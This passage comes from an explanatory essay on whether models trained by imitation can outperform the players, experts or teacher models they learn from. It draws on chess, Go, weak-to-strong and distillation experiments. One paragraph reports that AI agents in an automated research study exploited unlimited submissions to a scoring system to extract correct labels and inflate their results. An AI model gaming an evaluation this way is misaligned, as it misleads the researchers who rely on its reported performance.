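Checks from outside the model are more dependable. For example, a program that verifies mathematical proofs can reject an invalid step and make the model try again. Repeating each step also helps. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a system that computes the MD5 hash function through 196 dependent tool calls, and presents this as evidence against pessimism about long tasks. The system makes its arithmetic reliable by comparing repeated attempts. If a single attempt is right 99% of the time, the chance of getting all 196 steps right is 14%. If the system makes three independent attempts at each step and takes the majority answer, the chance rises to 94%. Like the chess players' vote, this method fails when the attempts share a mistake.

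LeCun's formula therefore applies to tasks in which errors are permanent, and on those tasks it applies equally to people and to systems trained by reinforcement learning. It gives no reason to expect an imitator to trail its source unless the imitator makes more errors or repairs fewer. An imitator of published text may well repair fewer, because authors usually delete their mistakes before publishing. The text then, like the careful driver's log, lacks examples of mistakes being corrected.

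### Asking for a good outcome

Lowering the temperature favours what the sources do most often. A user who wants what worked best can sometimes ask for it, as with the chimpanzee records that opened with "found figs". If the records of chess games carry a heading such as "White wins", a perfect predictor that reads it chooses White's moves with probability

P(move | win) = P(move) × P(win | move) / P(win)

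The imitator starts from the player's habits and shifts them towards the moves that won more often. Suppose a player chooses equally often between a solid move, which wins 60% of the time, and a reckless sacrifice, which wins 30% of the time. The player wins 45% of these games. Two thirds of those wins followed the solid move, so under the heading "White wins" the imitator plays it two thirds of the time. The imitator therefore wins 50% of its games, more than the player's 45% but less than the 60% it would win by always playing the solid move.

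Proposition 1 doesn't exclude this improvement, because the player never saw the heading. A network trained on these records still learns only to predict, but unlike a pure imitator, it has information about results.

The imitator keeps playing the sacrifice because some of the wins were lucky. If results depended almost entirely on luck, both moves would win about equally often, and the heading would barely change the imitator's play. For a single decision that ends in a win or a loss, the heading can't make the imitator worse than the player, because it only shifts probability towards moves that won more often. This guarantee doesn't hold when the user asks for a particular score.

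Chen and colleagues introduced Decision Transformer in 2021. The method labels each step of a recorded run with the sum of the rewards still to come (*ACT*, 2023). A transformer learns to predict the recorded action from this sum and the preceding events. After training, the operator enters a high target for total reward, and the transformer predicts what an agent that went on to earn that much would do. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this can yield a high-performing policy without the step-by-step estimates of future reward that many reinforcement learning methods use.

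Suppose the records show someone who takes a safe option half the time and a gamble the other half. The safe option always pays £5, and the gamble pays £10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so this person earns £3 on average. If the operator asks for £10, the model always gambles, because every record with a total of £10 contains the gamble. It then earns £1 on average, a third of the person's average. More data would not help, because the model already predicts correctly which choice was made in the £10 records. If the operator asks for £5, the model always takes the safe option and earns £5.

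*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, 2022) describes this failure and proposes a remedy called ESPER. ESPER groups similar runs and labels each with its group's average return, so that luck averages out. In the example, every gamble would be labelled £1 and every safe choice £5, so asking for the highest label would produce the safe choice. In tests on the puzzle game 2048 and on Connect Four against a partly random opponent, ESPER's returns were much closer to those requested than the returns achieved with ordinary labels.

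*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also reports what Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 about when this kind of training finds the best policy. Chance must play almost no part in what follows an action, the data must cover what an expert would do, and each return must point to a single best action. The gamble violates the first condition. The three conditions together are stricter than those for dynamic programming, which works out the value of each action from the values of the situations it leads to.

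The operator can also enter a target higher than any total in the records. Zhang and colleagues describe Decision Transformer as another route to transcendence, because such a target can prompt a better run than any in the training data. But the network was never trained on such a target, so the result depends on how well it generalises, as with Sutskever's imagined person of great wisdom. In the gambling example, no action could earn £20, and training does not determine what the model would do if someone asked for it.

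## Experiments in chess and Go

Chess and Go ratings put an imitator on the same scale as the people it imitates, because a program that has learned to predict human players' moves can also play rated games. Under the Elo formula, a player rated d points above an opponent should score on average 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, which is 64% for a gap of 100 points, 76% for 200 and 91% for 400.

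McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, chose chess partly because engines (programs built to win) already play better than any human, so a program can in principle match every level of human skill. Websites also record hundreds of millions of games between players ranging from beginners to the world champion. Their data came from Lichess, where the average rating was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

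Chess is also suitable for testing Zhang and colleagues' propositions about voting and temperature, because an imitator can receive the same position that the player saw.

Ratings are comparable only within one pool of opponents. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out that the same chess network is rated 2895 against people on Lichess and 2299 in a tournament of engines.

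### ChessFormer

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory with ChessFormer, a set of transformers with 50 million parameters each. They started from about a billion human games played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained each model only on games between players rated at or below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500.

The models take each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learn to predict the next character. Their input doesn't include the board position, the rules or the players' ratings. The result comes at the end of the string, so a user can't request a win by writing it at the start.

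To rate the models, the researchers first rated three weakened levels of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, by having them play several hundred games on Lichess against bots that imitate human players. The levels received ratings of about 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, which almost always selects the most probable output, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A 1500-rated player should score 95% against a 1000-rated one and 76% against a 1300-rated one. Elsewhere, the paper gives the model capped at 1000 a rating of about 1450, which would still give it 93% against its best sources. These two models surpassed their sources only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not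 surpass its sources.

The first two results refute the ceiling claim in practice, if the ratings are right. The models never played the people they had learned from, and their ratings depend on a chain of games between bots and engines. An error of several hundred points seems unlikely, because the bots at the start of the chain had played people on Lichess. The improvement at low temperature doesn't depend on the chain, because it is measured against the same model at higher temperatures.

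Even so, these imitators are much weaker than the best engines. A rating of 1500 is about 640 points below the strongest of the three Stockfish levels, so ChessFormer's expected score would be 2 or 3% against an opponent that is itself deliberately weakened.

### Whether voting explains the gain

Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a weak player may play reasonably well until making one serious blunder. If low-temperature sampling acts as a vote that removes such blunders, most of the improvement should come from a few critical positions.

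To check this, the researchers took 100 games that the model capped at 1000 played at a temperature of 0.001. For each move the model made, they drew 100 alternative moves from it at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. They repeated the comparison for a temperature of 0.75.

| Temperature | Average estimated chance of winning | Chose Stockfish's favourite move | Chose one of Stockfish's top five |
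|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The lowest temperature improved the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The gain was more than 5 points in some positions, but there was little change in many others, which fits the voting explanation. The model still missed Stockfish's top move about 70% of the time, so it seems to have improved more by avoiding bad moves than by finding the best ones.

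Voting also works only when mistakes vary, which might explain why the model capped at 1500 failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes such errors.

The measure of variety was the entropy of the moves people chose in the same position, scaled so that 0 means everyone played the same move and 1 means every legal move was equally common. Variety was highest in the games capped at 1000 and lowest in those capped at 1500. The measure covers only about 3,000 common positions in each dataset, because most positions after move 16 occur just once. It therefore mostly leaves out middlegames, where many games are decided.

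Three datasets are also too few to rule out other explanations. None of the models got much beyond a rating of 1500, but that could equally be because a small network that plays without seeing the board can't play much better. The evidence that variety matters is clearer in an artificial task, where the researchers could control the variety directly. Each of five simulated experts sorted random data into ten classes using a differently distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

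### Maia

Maia, the project behind the bots used to rate Stockfish, was designed to imitate human players rather than beat them. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine networks, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in the same 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. They adapted the design of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns by playing against itself, but trained on human games instead.

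They then tested how often each program predicted the exact move a person had made. Each band's test set had about 500,000 positions and excluded opening moves and moves made with under 30 seconds left.

| Program | Best accuracy | Band it predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |
| Strongest Leela tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
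| Strongest Stockfish tested | 41.1% | 1900 |

Every Maia model predicted human moves better than every engine in all nine rating bands, although the engines would easily beat those players. Predicting a weak player's moves is therefore a different skill from beating that player. Letting Maia search ahead before choosing a move lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, even though such search is essential to Leela's strength.

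The predictions also show that a vote could remove only the random part of human error. When a person makes a terrible mistake, such as losing the queen for nothing, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time, while a random guess among 20 legal moves would be right 5% of the time. As CSSLab (2020), the group behind Maia, explains, such mistakes would be unpredictable if weak players were simply good players who blunder at random. Players at the same level therefore share some of their mistakes, and a vote would preserve these. *Maia-2* (2024), which describes a successor that covers all skill levels with one network, reports that bad moves are still harder to predict than good ones because they are more random.

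Maia plays the move it rates most probable, so it plays at a temperature of zero. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues write that every version plays above the level of its training games. They compare Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes tend to average out. The bots' profiles on Lichess support this for Maia 1100 but not for Maia 1900:

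| Bot | Rating of the players it imitates | Rating list | Bot's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1100–1199 | Lichess blitz | 1459 |
| Maia 1100 | 1100–1199 | Lichess rapid | 1510 |
| Maia 1100 | 1100–1199 | Lichess classical | 1605 |
| Maia 1900 | 1900–1999 | Lichess blitz | 1644 |
| Maia 1900 | 1900–1999 | Lichess rapid | 1751 |

These ratings change from game to game, but other publications give similar figures for Maia 1100. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) gives it a blitz rating of 1487, and *ChessArena* (2025) puts it at roughly 1600. Maia 1100 plays at least 300 points above the players it imitates, while Maia 1900 plays at least 150 points below the players it imitates. In blitz, Maia 1900's expected score against Maia 1100 is 74%, whereas a 1900-rated player's expected score against an 1100-rated player is 99%.

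Like ChessFormer, this project produced imitators that beat weak players but not stronger ones. Stronger players may make fewer scattered mistakes that a vote could remove, or they may rely more on looking several moves ahead, which is hard to reproduce in one forward pass. People may also have learned to exploit a bot's predictable habits. The ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that the same training method can produce an imitator stronger or weaker than the players it imitates.

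### Human games against self-play in Go

In Go, researchers have played networks that imitate people against networks trained to win. DeepMind built the first version of its program AlphaGo by training a network on 30 million positions from human games. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), this network predicted 57.0% of human moves in the test set. DeepMind then trained it further by reinforcement learning, in games against earlier versions of itself. The new network won 80% of its games against the original, a gap of about 240 Elo points. Both networks had the same design, so the gap came from the further training.

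DeepMind (2017) announced a later version, AlphaGo Zero, that started from random play and used no human games. For comparison, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained a second network of the same design on amateur games. They tested how well each network predicted the moves of professionals:

| Training | Network size | Professional moves predicted |
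|---|---|---|
| Human games, 3 days | 20 blocks | 54.3% |
| Self-play, 3 days | 20 blocks | 49.0% |
| Self-play, 40 days | 40 blocks | 51.3% |

The human-trained network was better at predicting human moves, and it also played better at first. But when both networks played with the same kind of search, the self-trained player overtook the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues suggest that the self-trained player may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

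"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" says that human data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained to copy experts. Its experiment doesn't test this directly, because the human-trained player used search and wasn't rated against the amateurs it had learned from. The experiment does show that better prediction of human moves doesn't always mean better play. Systems that start with human data can still surpass humans if other training follows. AlphaGo Master, which combined human data with AlphaGo Zero's algorithm, beat leading professionals 60–0 online before losing 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero.

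AlphaGo Zero itself learns partly by imitation, but its source keeps improving:

1. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search uses these suggestions to explore 1,600 possible continuations, and records how often it tried each move.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities match the search's choices and its estimate matches the eventual winner.
4. The improved network guides the next search.

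Step 3 lowers a cross-entropy loss, as training on human games does, but the imitated agent is the network combined with a search. This combination usually chooses better moves than the network alone. Once the network alone can choose moves as well as the combination did, it can guide a stronger search.

The network is still much weaker than the agent it imitates. After 40 days of training, it was rated 3,055 when playing without search, compared with 5,185 for the full program. That 2,130-point gap gives the network an expected score of about 1 in 200,000 against the full program. Yet the network alone was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144. An imitator can be far weaker than its source and still be excellent by human standards if the source is strong enough.

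### Later imitators of people and engines

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used one network design to imitate both people and an engine. (This work is separate from the ChessFormer experiments.) Their model of human play, Maia-3, predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia on the same positions. KataGo HumanSL, a comparable model for Go, takes the position, the players' ranks and the date of the match as input (*Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games*, 2025). Researchers judge such models by how well they predict human moves, so better results don't show whether the models play better than the people they imitate.

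Monroe and colleagues trained a network to imitate the chess engine Leela, using games Leela had played against itself with search. In a pool of engines, the network reached a rating of 2374 when it chose its move in one forward pass, and 2466 when it evaluated the position after every legal move. Leela used the same network with search to beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer tournament. The imitator therefore keeps much of the engine's strength but needs search to compete with the best engines.

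Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve a network of this kind beyond imitation through self-play without search. Its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on chess puzzles and from 77% to 81% on checkmates in four moves, but its playing strength barely changed. The original network had ranked the right move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed. The extra training could move these second choices into first place, but it recovered no solution to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%. Another version, trained only on puzzles, made the largest gains on puzzles but lost about 260 rating points, which corresponds to an expected score of 18% against the original network.

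Imitating a stronger source doesn't help much if the imitation is poor. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes language models that each imitate one grandmaster. They scored 57.8% to 65.6% against Stockfish at level 0, which a real grandmaster would beat almost every time. Preventing illegal moves raised their scores by 11 to 15 points, so part of the shortfall came from errors that grandmasters don't make. Combining several of these models produced a better player than any of them alone, but it was still far weaker than the grandmasters.

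*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar shortfall in Go. An image-generating model matched the move of KataGo, a strong engine, 11.3% of the time when trained on 100,000 positions and 20.9% when trained on a million. A majority vote among the model's own answers raised the match rate to 27.9%. Since the model imitated only one source, voting here removes errors that the model itself added.

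An imitator can also have abilities beyond those of the player it copies. *UniMaia* (2026) describes a model that imitates people at a requested rating but is built on the frozen network of a strong engine. When the requested rating is far below any in its human training games, the model's play becomes stronger again, probably because of the engine network. This resembles Yudkowsky's actress, who can play a less capable person. But the model's extra ability came from earlier training on an engine's games, so the example doesn't show that imitating weak players would create it.

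### What a closed game leaves out

Chess has few legal moves in each position, so players who have the same good idea choose the same move, and a model trained on their games gives that move a higher probability. Lowering a language model's temperature makes it favor the most common next token, but programmers who fix the same bug may write quite different code, so favoring that token does not necessarily produce the most common solution or the best one.

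Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved the scores of several language models on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. But most of these questions have a short answer in the passage, which makes voting nearly as easy as in chess. The researchers also note that their theory assumes the situations in use match those in training, which fails when a model has to combine ideas in new ways.

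Chess is also a poor test of Yudkowsky's argument that prediction can require more ability than acting. The writer in his factoring example has hidden information that would help an imitator do better, but a chess player has only private plans. When an imitator beats the players by averaging out their mistakes, we therefore don't learn whether inferring what an author knew would make a language model more capable.

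The success of self-play is just as hard to extend to open-ended work. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training, at about 0.4 seconds a move, and the rules determined the winner of each. A scientist may wait years to learn whether a research programme was worthwhile, and other scientists may still disagree.

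## Experiments with language models that learn from weaker, stronger or narrower teachers

Nobody can rate everyone who writes on the internet the way chess players are rated, so a language model can't be compared with the best of them. Experimenters therefore train models on sources whose abilities they know, such as simulated experts or other language models. They usually call the source the teacher and the imitator the student.

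### Simulated experts with different knowledge

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the earlier theory of when an imitator outperforms all its sources. Their version covers experts who write about different subjects. They built a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts. A language model invented the names, so no student model could have seen the facts before. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs of sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss."

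The researchers fine-tuned language models on these paragraphs, meaning they trained existing models further on the new text. They scored each model by the share of true facts it could complete. Their taxonomy divides transcendence into denoising, selection and generalisation.

Denoising, the voting effect that helped the chess imitators, requires the experts' errors to be uncorrelated. In this test, each expert believed the truth about a fact with a fixed probability and otherwise believed a random falsehood of the same kind, such as the wrong city. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the student completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it always chose its most probable output. At a temperature of 1, it was right about as often as a single expert.

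On a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 experts give the correct answer. If the other 80 split evenly among 40 false answers, each false answer gets only two votes.

Selection can work even when most people share a misconception, which would defeat a vote, provided that they rarely write about the subject. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that an imitator sampling at a temperature of 1 can beat both only if

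average of (rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b) > 0

where r is an expert's expected reward on a question and g is that expert's share of the training text on it. For the two chess players who are 90% accurate in their own phase of the game and 50% in the other's, the product is 0.4 × 1 everywhere if each supplies only the moves they are good at, and zero if both contribute equally to every position.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. For example, an expert who is right 90% of the time on everything might write 90% of the text, and someone who is right 50% of the time might write the rest. The average is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, but the imitator is right only 86% of the time, less often than the better expert.

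To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert correct knowledge of 1% or 10% of all the facts. They also varied how strictly experts kept to their own subjects. At the strictest setting, an expert's chance of writing down a fact equalled their accuracy in its cluster. At the loosest, an expert who knew nothing about a cluster still wrote down 20% of the facts they came across in it. Students did better when experts were stricter, and came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts. But the false beliefs still seem to have been random substitutions, so voting probably contributed. The test doesn't show how well selection works against a misconception that most writers share.

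In generalisation, the student answers questions that no single expert could. For example, one expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss and another might know who governs Galadron Abyss, but neither can name the governor of the place where Glimmerhold died. The training text for this test included 80,000 two-step facts where one expert knew both steps. The student, a model with a billion parameters, correctly answered 34% of the two-step questions whose steps were known to different experts, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Rewording the one-step facts in several ways raised this to 37%. Letting the student write down the intermediate answer raised it to over 60%, because it then had to recall only one fact at a time.

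Here the data must contain enough examples of facts being combined. A student can memorise every two-step answer separately, which takes one entry per example, or it can store the one-step facts and look up two in a row, which takes one entry per fact plus a fixed amount of storage for learning to combine them. If training favours the simpler solution, the student should switch to combining once the two-step examples outnumber the one-step facts by more than that fixed amount. In the experiment there were 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, but the student failed on most of the questions. Either combining facts within a forward pass takes a great deal of extra storage, or training doesn't reliably find the simplest solution.

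Abreu and colleagues state that their framework leaves out "skill discovery". Every answer they tested was either in the text or followed from two facts in it. The experiments therefore did not test whether a network would make a discovery, such as a theory of a new disease that none of the doctors writing case histories had thought of.

### Strong students with weak teachers

A student can also start out knowing more than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this case at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. For each task, they

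1. fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples,
2. fine-tuned a large model on the small model's labels, including the wrong ones, and
3. fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the two models the student had recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (large model with correct labels − teacher)

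If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student closes 50% of the gap between the teacher and the large model. A student that scores the same as its teacher closes 0%.

| Task | Share recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | Most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence in the student's own answers raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
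| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% for some narrow gaps | Training a chain of students of increasing size, each teaching the next, helped most with the largest students |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Next-token training on the replies beforehand added roughly 10 to 20 points |

Students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting, which they could do only by not copying some of the teachers' mistakes. Imitation can't explain this, because a student that copied every label its teacher would give, including the wrong ones, would perform only as well as the teacher.

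For example, suppose a weak teacher labels film reviews as positive or negative and mislabels the sarcastic ones. A large base model was trained on many reviews, and its internal representations may already separate praise from complaint. A small adjustment is enough to connect that distinction to the labels, while reproducing the teacher's errors on sarcastic reviews would take further changes.

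Several of the results fit this explanation. When the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to learn the teacher's errors, even during its first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, though finding that moment requires the correct labels. Larger students also agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to copy them. On many tasks, the largest models did about as well from five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as from fine-tuning, which suggests they already had most of the knowledge they needed.

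Most of that knowledge also came from imitating human text, and Burns and colleagues warn that this text probably discussed many of the test tasks. The student had in effect learned from human authors before it learned from the weak model, so beating the weak model doesn't show whether it could beat the human authors. In a separate experiment, an old image classifier labelled pictures for a newer network that had learned from images without any labels. The student again did much better than its teacher, and here its prior knowledge didn't come from copying anyone's answers.

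Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the role of prior knowledge more directly in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used 154 saved versions of one language model and 317 of another, taken throughout pre-training, the initial stage of next-token prediction. They trained each version on a smaller model's judgements of which chatbot replies were more helpful or harmless. The earliest versions, including roughly the first 15 of the first model, did not outperform their teacher. Later versions did, and their performance then levelled off. The researchers trained only a single layer added to the student's frozen network, so the student depended heavily on what it had learned in pre-training. The difference between early and later versions might be smaller if the whole network were trained.

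Theoretical work reaches similar conclusions. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows in a simplified model that a student can beat its teacher if pre-training gave the student features better suited to the task. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes the main limits to the teacher's quality and to training the student for too long on the teacher's labels.

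Some students can learn without a teacher. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a set of logically consistent labels that the base model can easily predict from one another. On a test of common misconceptions and a set of school mathematics problems, fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on correct ones. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which the supervision comes from the pre-trained model itself. If this account is right, a weak teacher helps partly just by indicating which task the student should perform.

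The share recovered also depends heavily on the training method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), two people spent seven days tuning four existing methods for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and their best result was 23%. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then took five days to develop methods that reached 97%. Several of these methods use the student's own judgement, for example by giving more weight to labels that agree with the student's internal representations.

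The 97% figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit unlimited answers to the scoring system, and some exploited this to extract correct labels. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data. But when the researchers tried another leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score improved by only half a point, which was within the noise.

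### Weak students with strong teachers

In 2023, many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning smaller models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. The results initially looked excellent. In blind comparisons, paid raters judged about 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

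The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student model also did so 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% after it. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But when asked how one machine learning method improved on another, the best student gave a well-organised answer that was completely wrong.

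On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the effect of imitation depended on what the training data covered:

| Student | Before imitation | After training on general ChatGPT conversations | After training on 6,000 factual questions answered by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. By Burns and colleagues' measure, training on the factual questions closed 64% of the larger student's gap to ChatGPT, while training on the general conversations widened it. Six thousand questions can't have covered more than a small part of the material on the test, so much of the gain probably came from learning to give short factual answers from information already stored in the model.

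The loss weights all tokens equally, which helps explain why the student learned style first. Every ChatGPT answer in the data shows ChatGPT's tone and layout, but any particular fact appears in only a few. Training on facts the student doesn't know can even do harm, because it rewards confident answers whether or not the student has any basis for them.

Gudibande and colleagues found that using a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data. They concluded that a model's abilities come mainly from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use them. However, their imitation data was only about a thousandth the size of a model's pre-training data. The experiment shows that a model learns little from a small, general sample of a teacher's answers, but it might learn more from a much larger or better-chosen sample.

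### Learning from a teacher's written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, called a trace, before they answer. Developers now train smaller models on these traces as well as the answers. This is a form of distillation, which means training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs.

*Beyond the Answer* (2026) compares training on answers alone with training on the teacher's original traces, using four student models and examples from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. On further MuSiQue questions, the students did better after training on answers alone. On a different set of multi-step questions, all four did better after training on the traces. Answers alone seem to have taught the students more about MuSiQue in particular, while the traces taught them something that carried over to other questions.

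Stronger teachers don't always write better traces for a given student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites earlier findings that small models can struggle with stronger models' traces and that a teacher of intermediate size is sometimes best. A trace may skip a step that the teacher can infer but the student can't. The paper proposes showing the student part of a correct trace and measuring how often it can finish the problem from there.

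Rewriting a teacher's reasoning traces to make them easier for the student to follow can improve results without a stronger teacher. In *Beyond the Answer*, all four students did better on both sets of questions when trained on traces rewritten to suit them than when trained on the original traces or on the answers alone. *TraceForge* (2026) kept the questions and answers the same but used traces in the style of the student's model family, and reports gains of 3.7 and 7.1 points over the teacher's own traces.

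Some evidence also suggests that students learn more than how a trace looks. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) compares which sentences a teacher and a student attend to most when reading the same 128 traces. After distillation, the sentences the student attended to most were more similar to the teacher's. The student may have learned part of the teacher's method, but two models can attend to the same sentence and use it differently.

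Distillation can also strengthen reasoning that the student was already capable of. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) describes a way to distinguish this from learning new reasoning from the teacher, by comparing the probabilities that the teacher, the original student and the distilled student assign to the same sentence. Some sentences come mainly from the teacher, while others are ones that the teacher and the original student could both already produce and that distillation made more probable.

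These students learn by imitation, but their teachers' abilities may have come from other kinds of training. The teacher in *Hiding in Plain Sight* was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning. A student can therefore copy an ability that an earlier model gained by being scored on results. The student's success would show that imitation can pass on the ability, but not that imitating human text could have produced it.

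### How one teacher can produce very different students

How well a student does depends on more than its teacher's ability. Training on ChatGPT's answers raised or lowered the same model's factual score, depending on what the answers covered. A large model surpassed the same small teacher only after enough pre-training. A student trained on the 100 simulated experts was right far more often than any one of them.

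The experts in that last case helped because they made different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether something similar holds between one teacher and one student. They measured how similar two models' answers are after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. Only agreement above 82% suggests they share weaknesses.

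Across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, strong students gained more from weak teachers on tasks where the two were less alike. Goel and colleagues attribute this to complementary knowledge, meaning that the teacher is right about some things the student gets wrong. If so, a weak teacher can add knowledge as well as bring out what the student already has. But the evidence is a correlation, and tasks where the two models are less alike may have other features that affect the gain.

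The same work found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If this continues, a student trained on the outputs of several leading models will have fewer independent errors to average out, and adding another leading model as a teacher will help less than adding one that fails on different questions.

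## Experiments that compare difficulty of prediction with what is learned

What a student model learns depends on its teacher and on what the model has to work out to predict that teacher. Several experiments measure prediction and other abilities separately. In the simplest, people and language models do the same prediction task.

### People against models at predicting the next word

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) built a website where players guessed the next token in a passage from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. After each guess, the player saw the correct token and guessed the one after it. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses in total.

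The players were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, beat every player. Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored only 26% to 32%.

Some of the gap arose because many tokens are word fragments and the players had not studied how the models divide text. When the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, the gap narrowed considerably. But this filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do, so it may have favoured the players.

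To compare losses, the researchers also needed people's probabilities. People can't realistically write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so a second experiment showed players two candidates, the real next token and one generated by GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Players said how likely each was to be the real one. The ratios between these estimates are enough to work out the probability a player gives the real token. For example, if someone thinks one other token is half as likely as the real one, another is a tenth as likely, and the rest are negligible, they give the real token a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 62.5%.

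By this estimate, people had a higher loss than GPT-2 small. The estimate is rough because it rests on 120 passages and players could choose from only eleven probabilities between 1% and 99%. People are also bad at giving calibrated probabilities, so someone who ranked the words well but was overconfident would get a high loss. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore conclude only that human loss is high.

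GPT-2 small was better than people at predicting human writing but worse at writing. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to estimate how likely each one is. Much of what helps the predictor, such as knowing which towns web pages mention most, does little to make a text coherent.

GPT-2 small is a counterexample to the difficulty claim. It was trained on a task that people do badly and learned to do it better than they can, but it did not become more capable than they are overall. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models' advantage may come from storing more general knowledge than people do, and that a good next-token predictor may still be bad at planning.

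### Centaur

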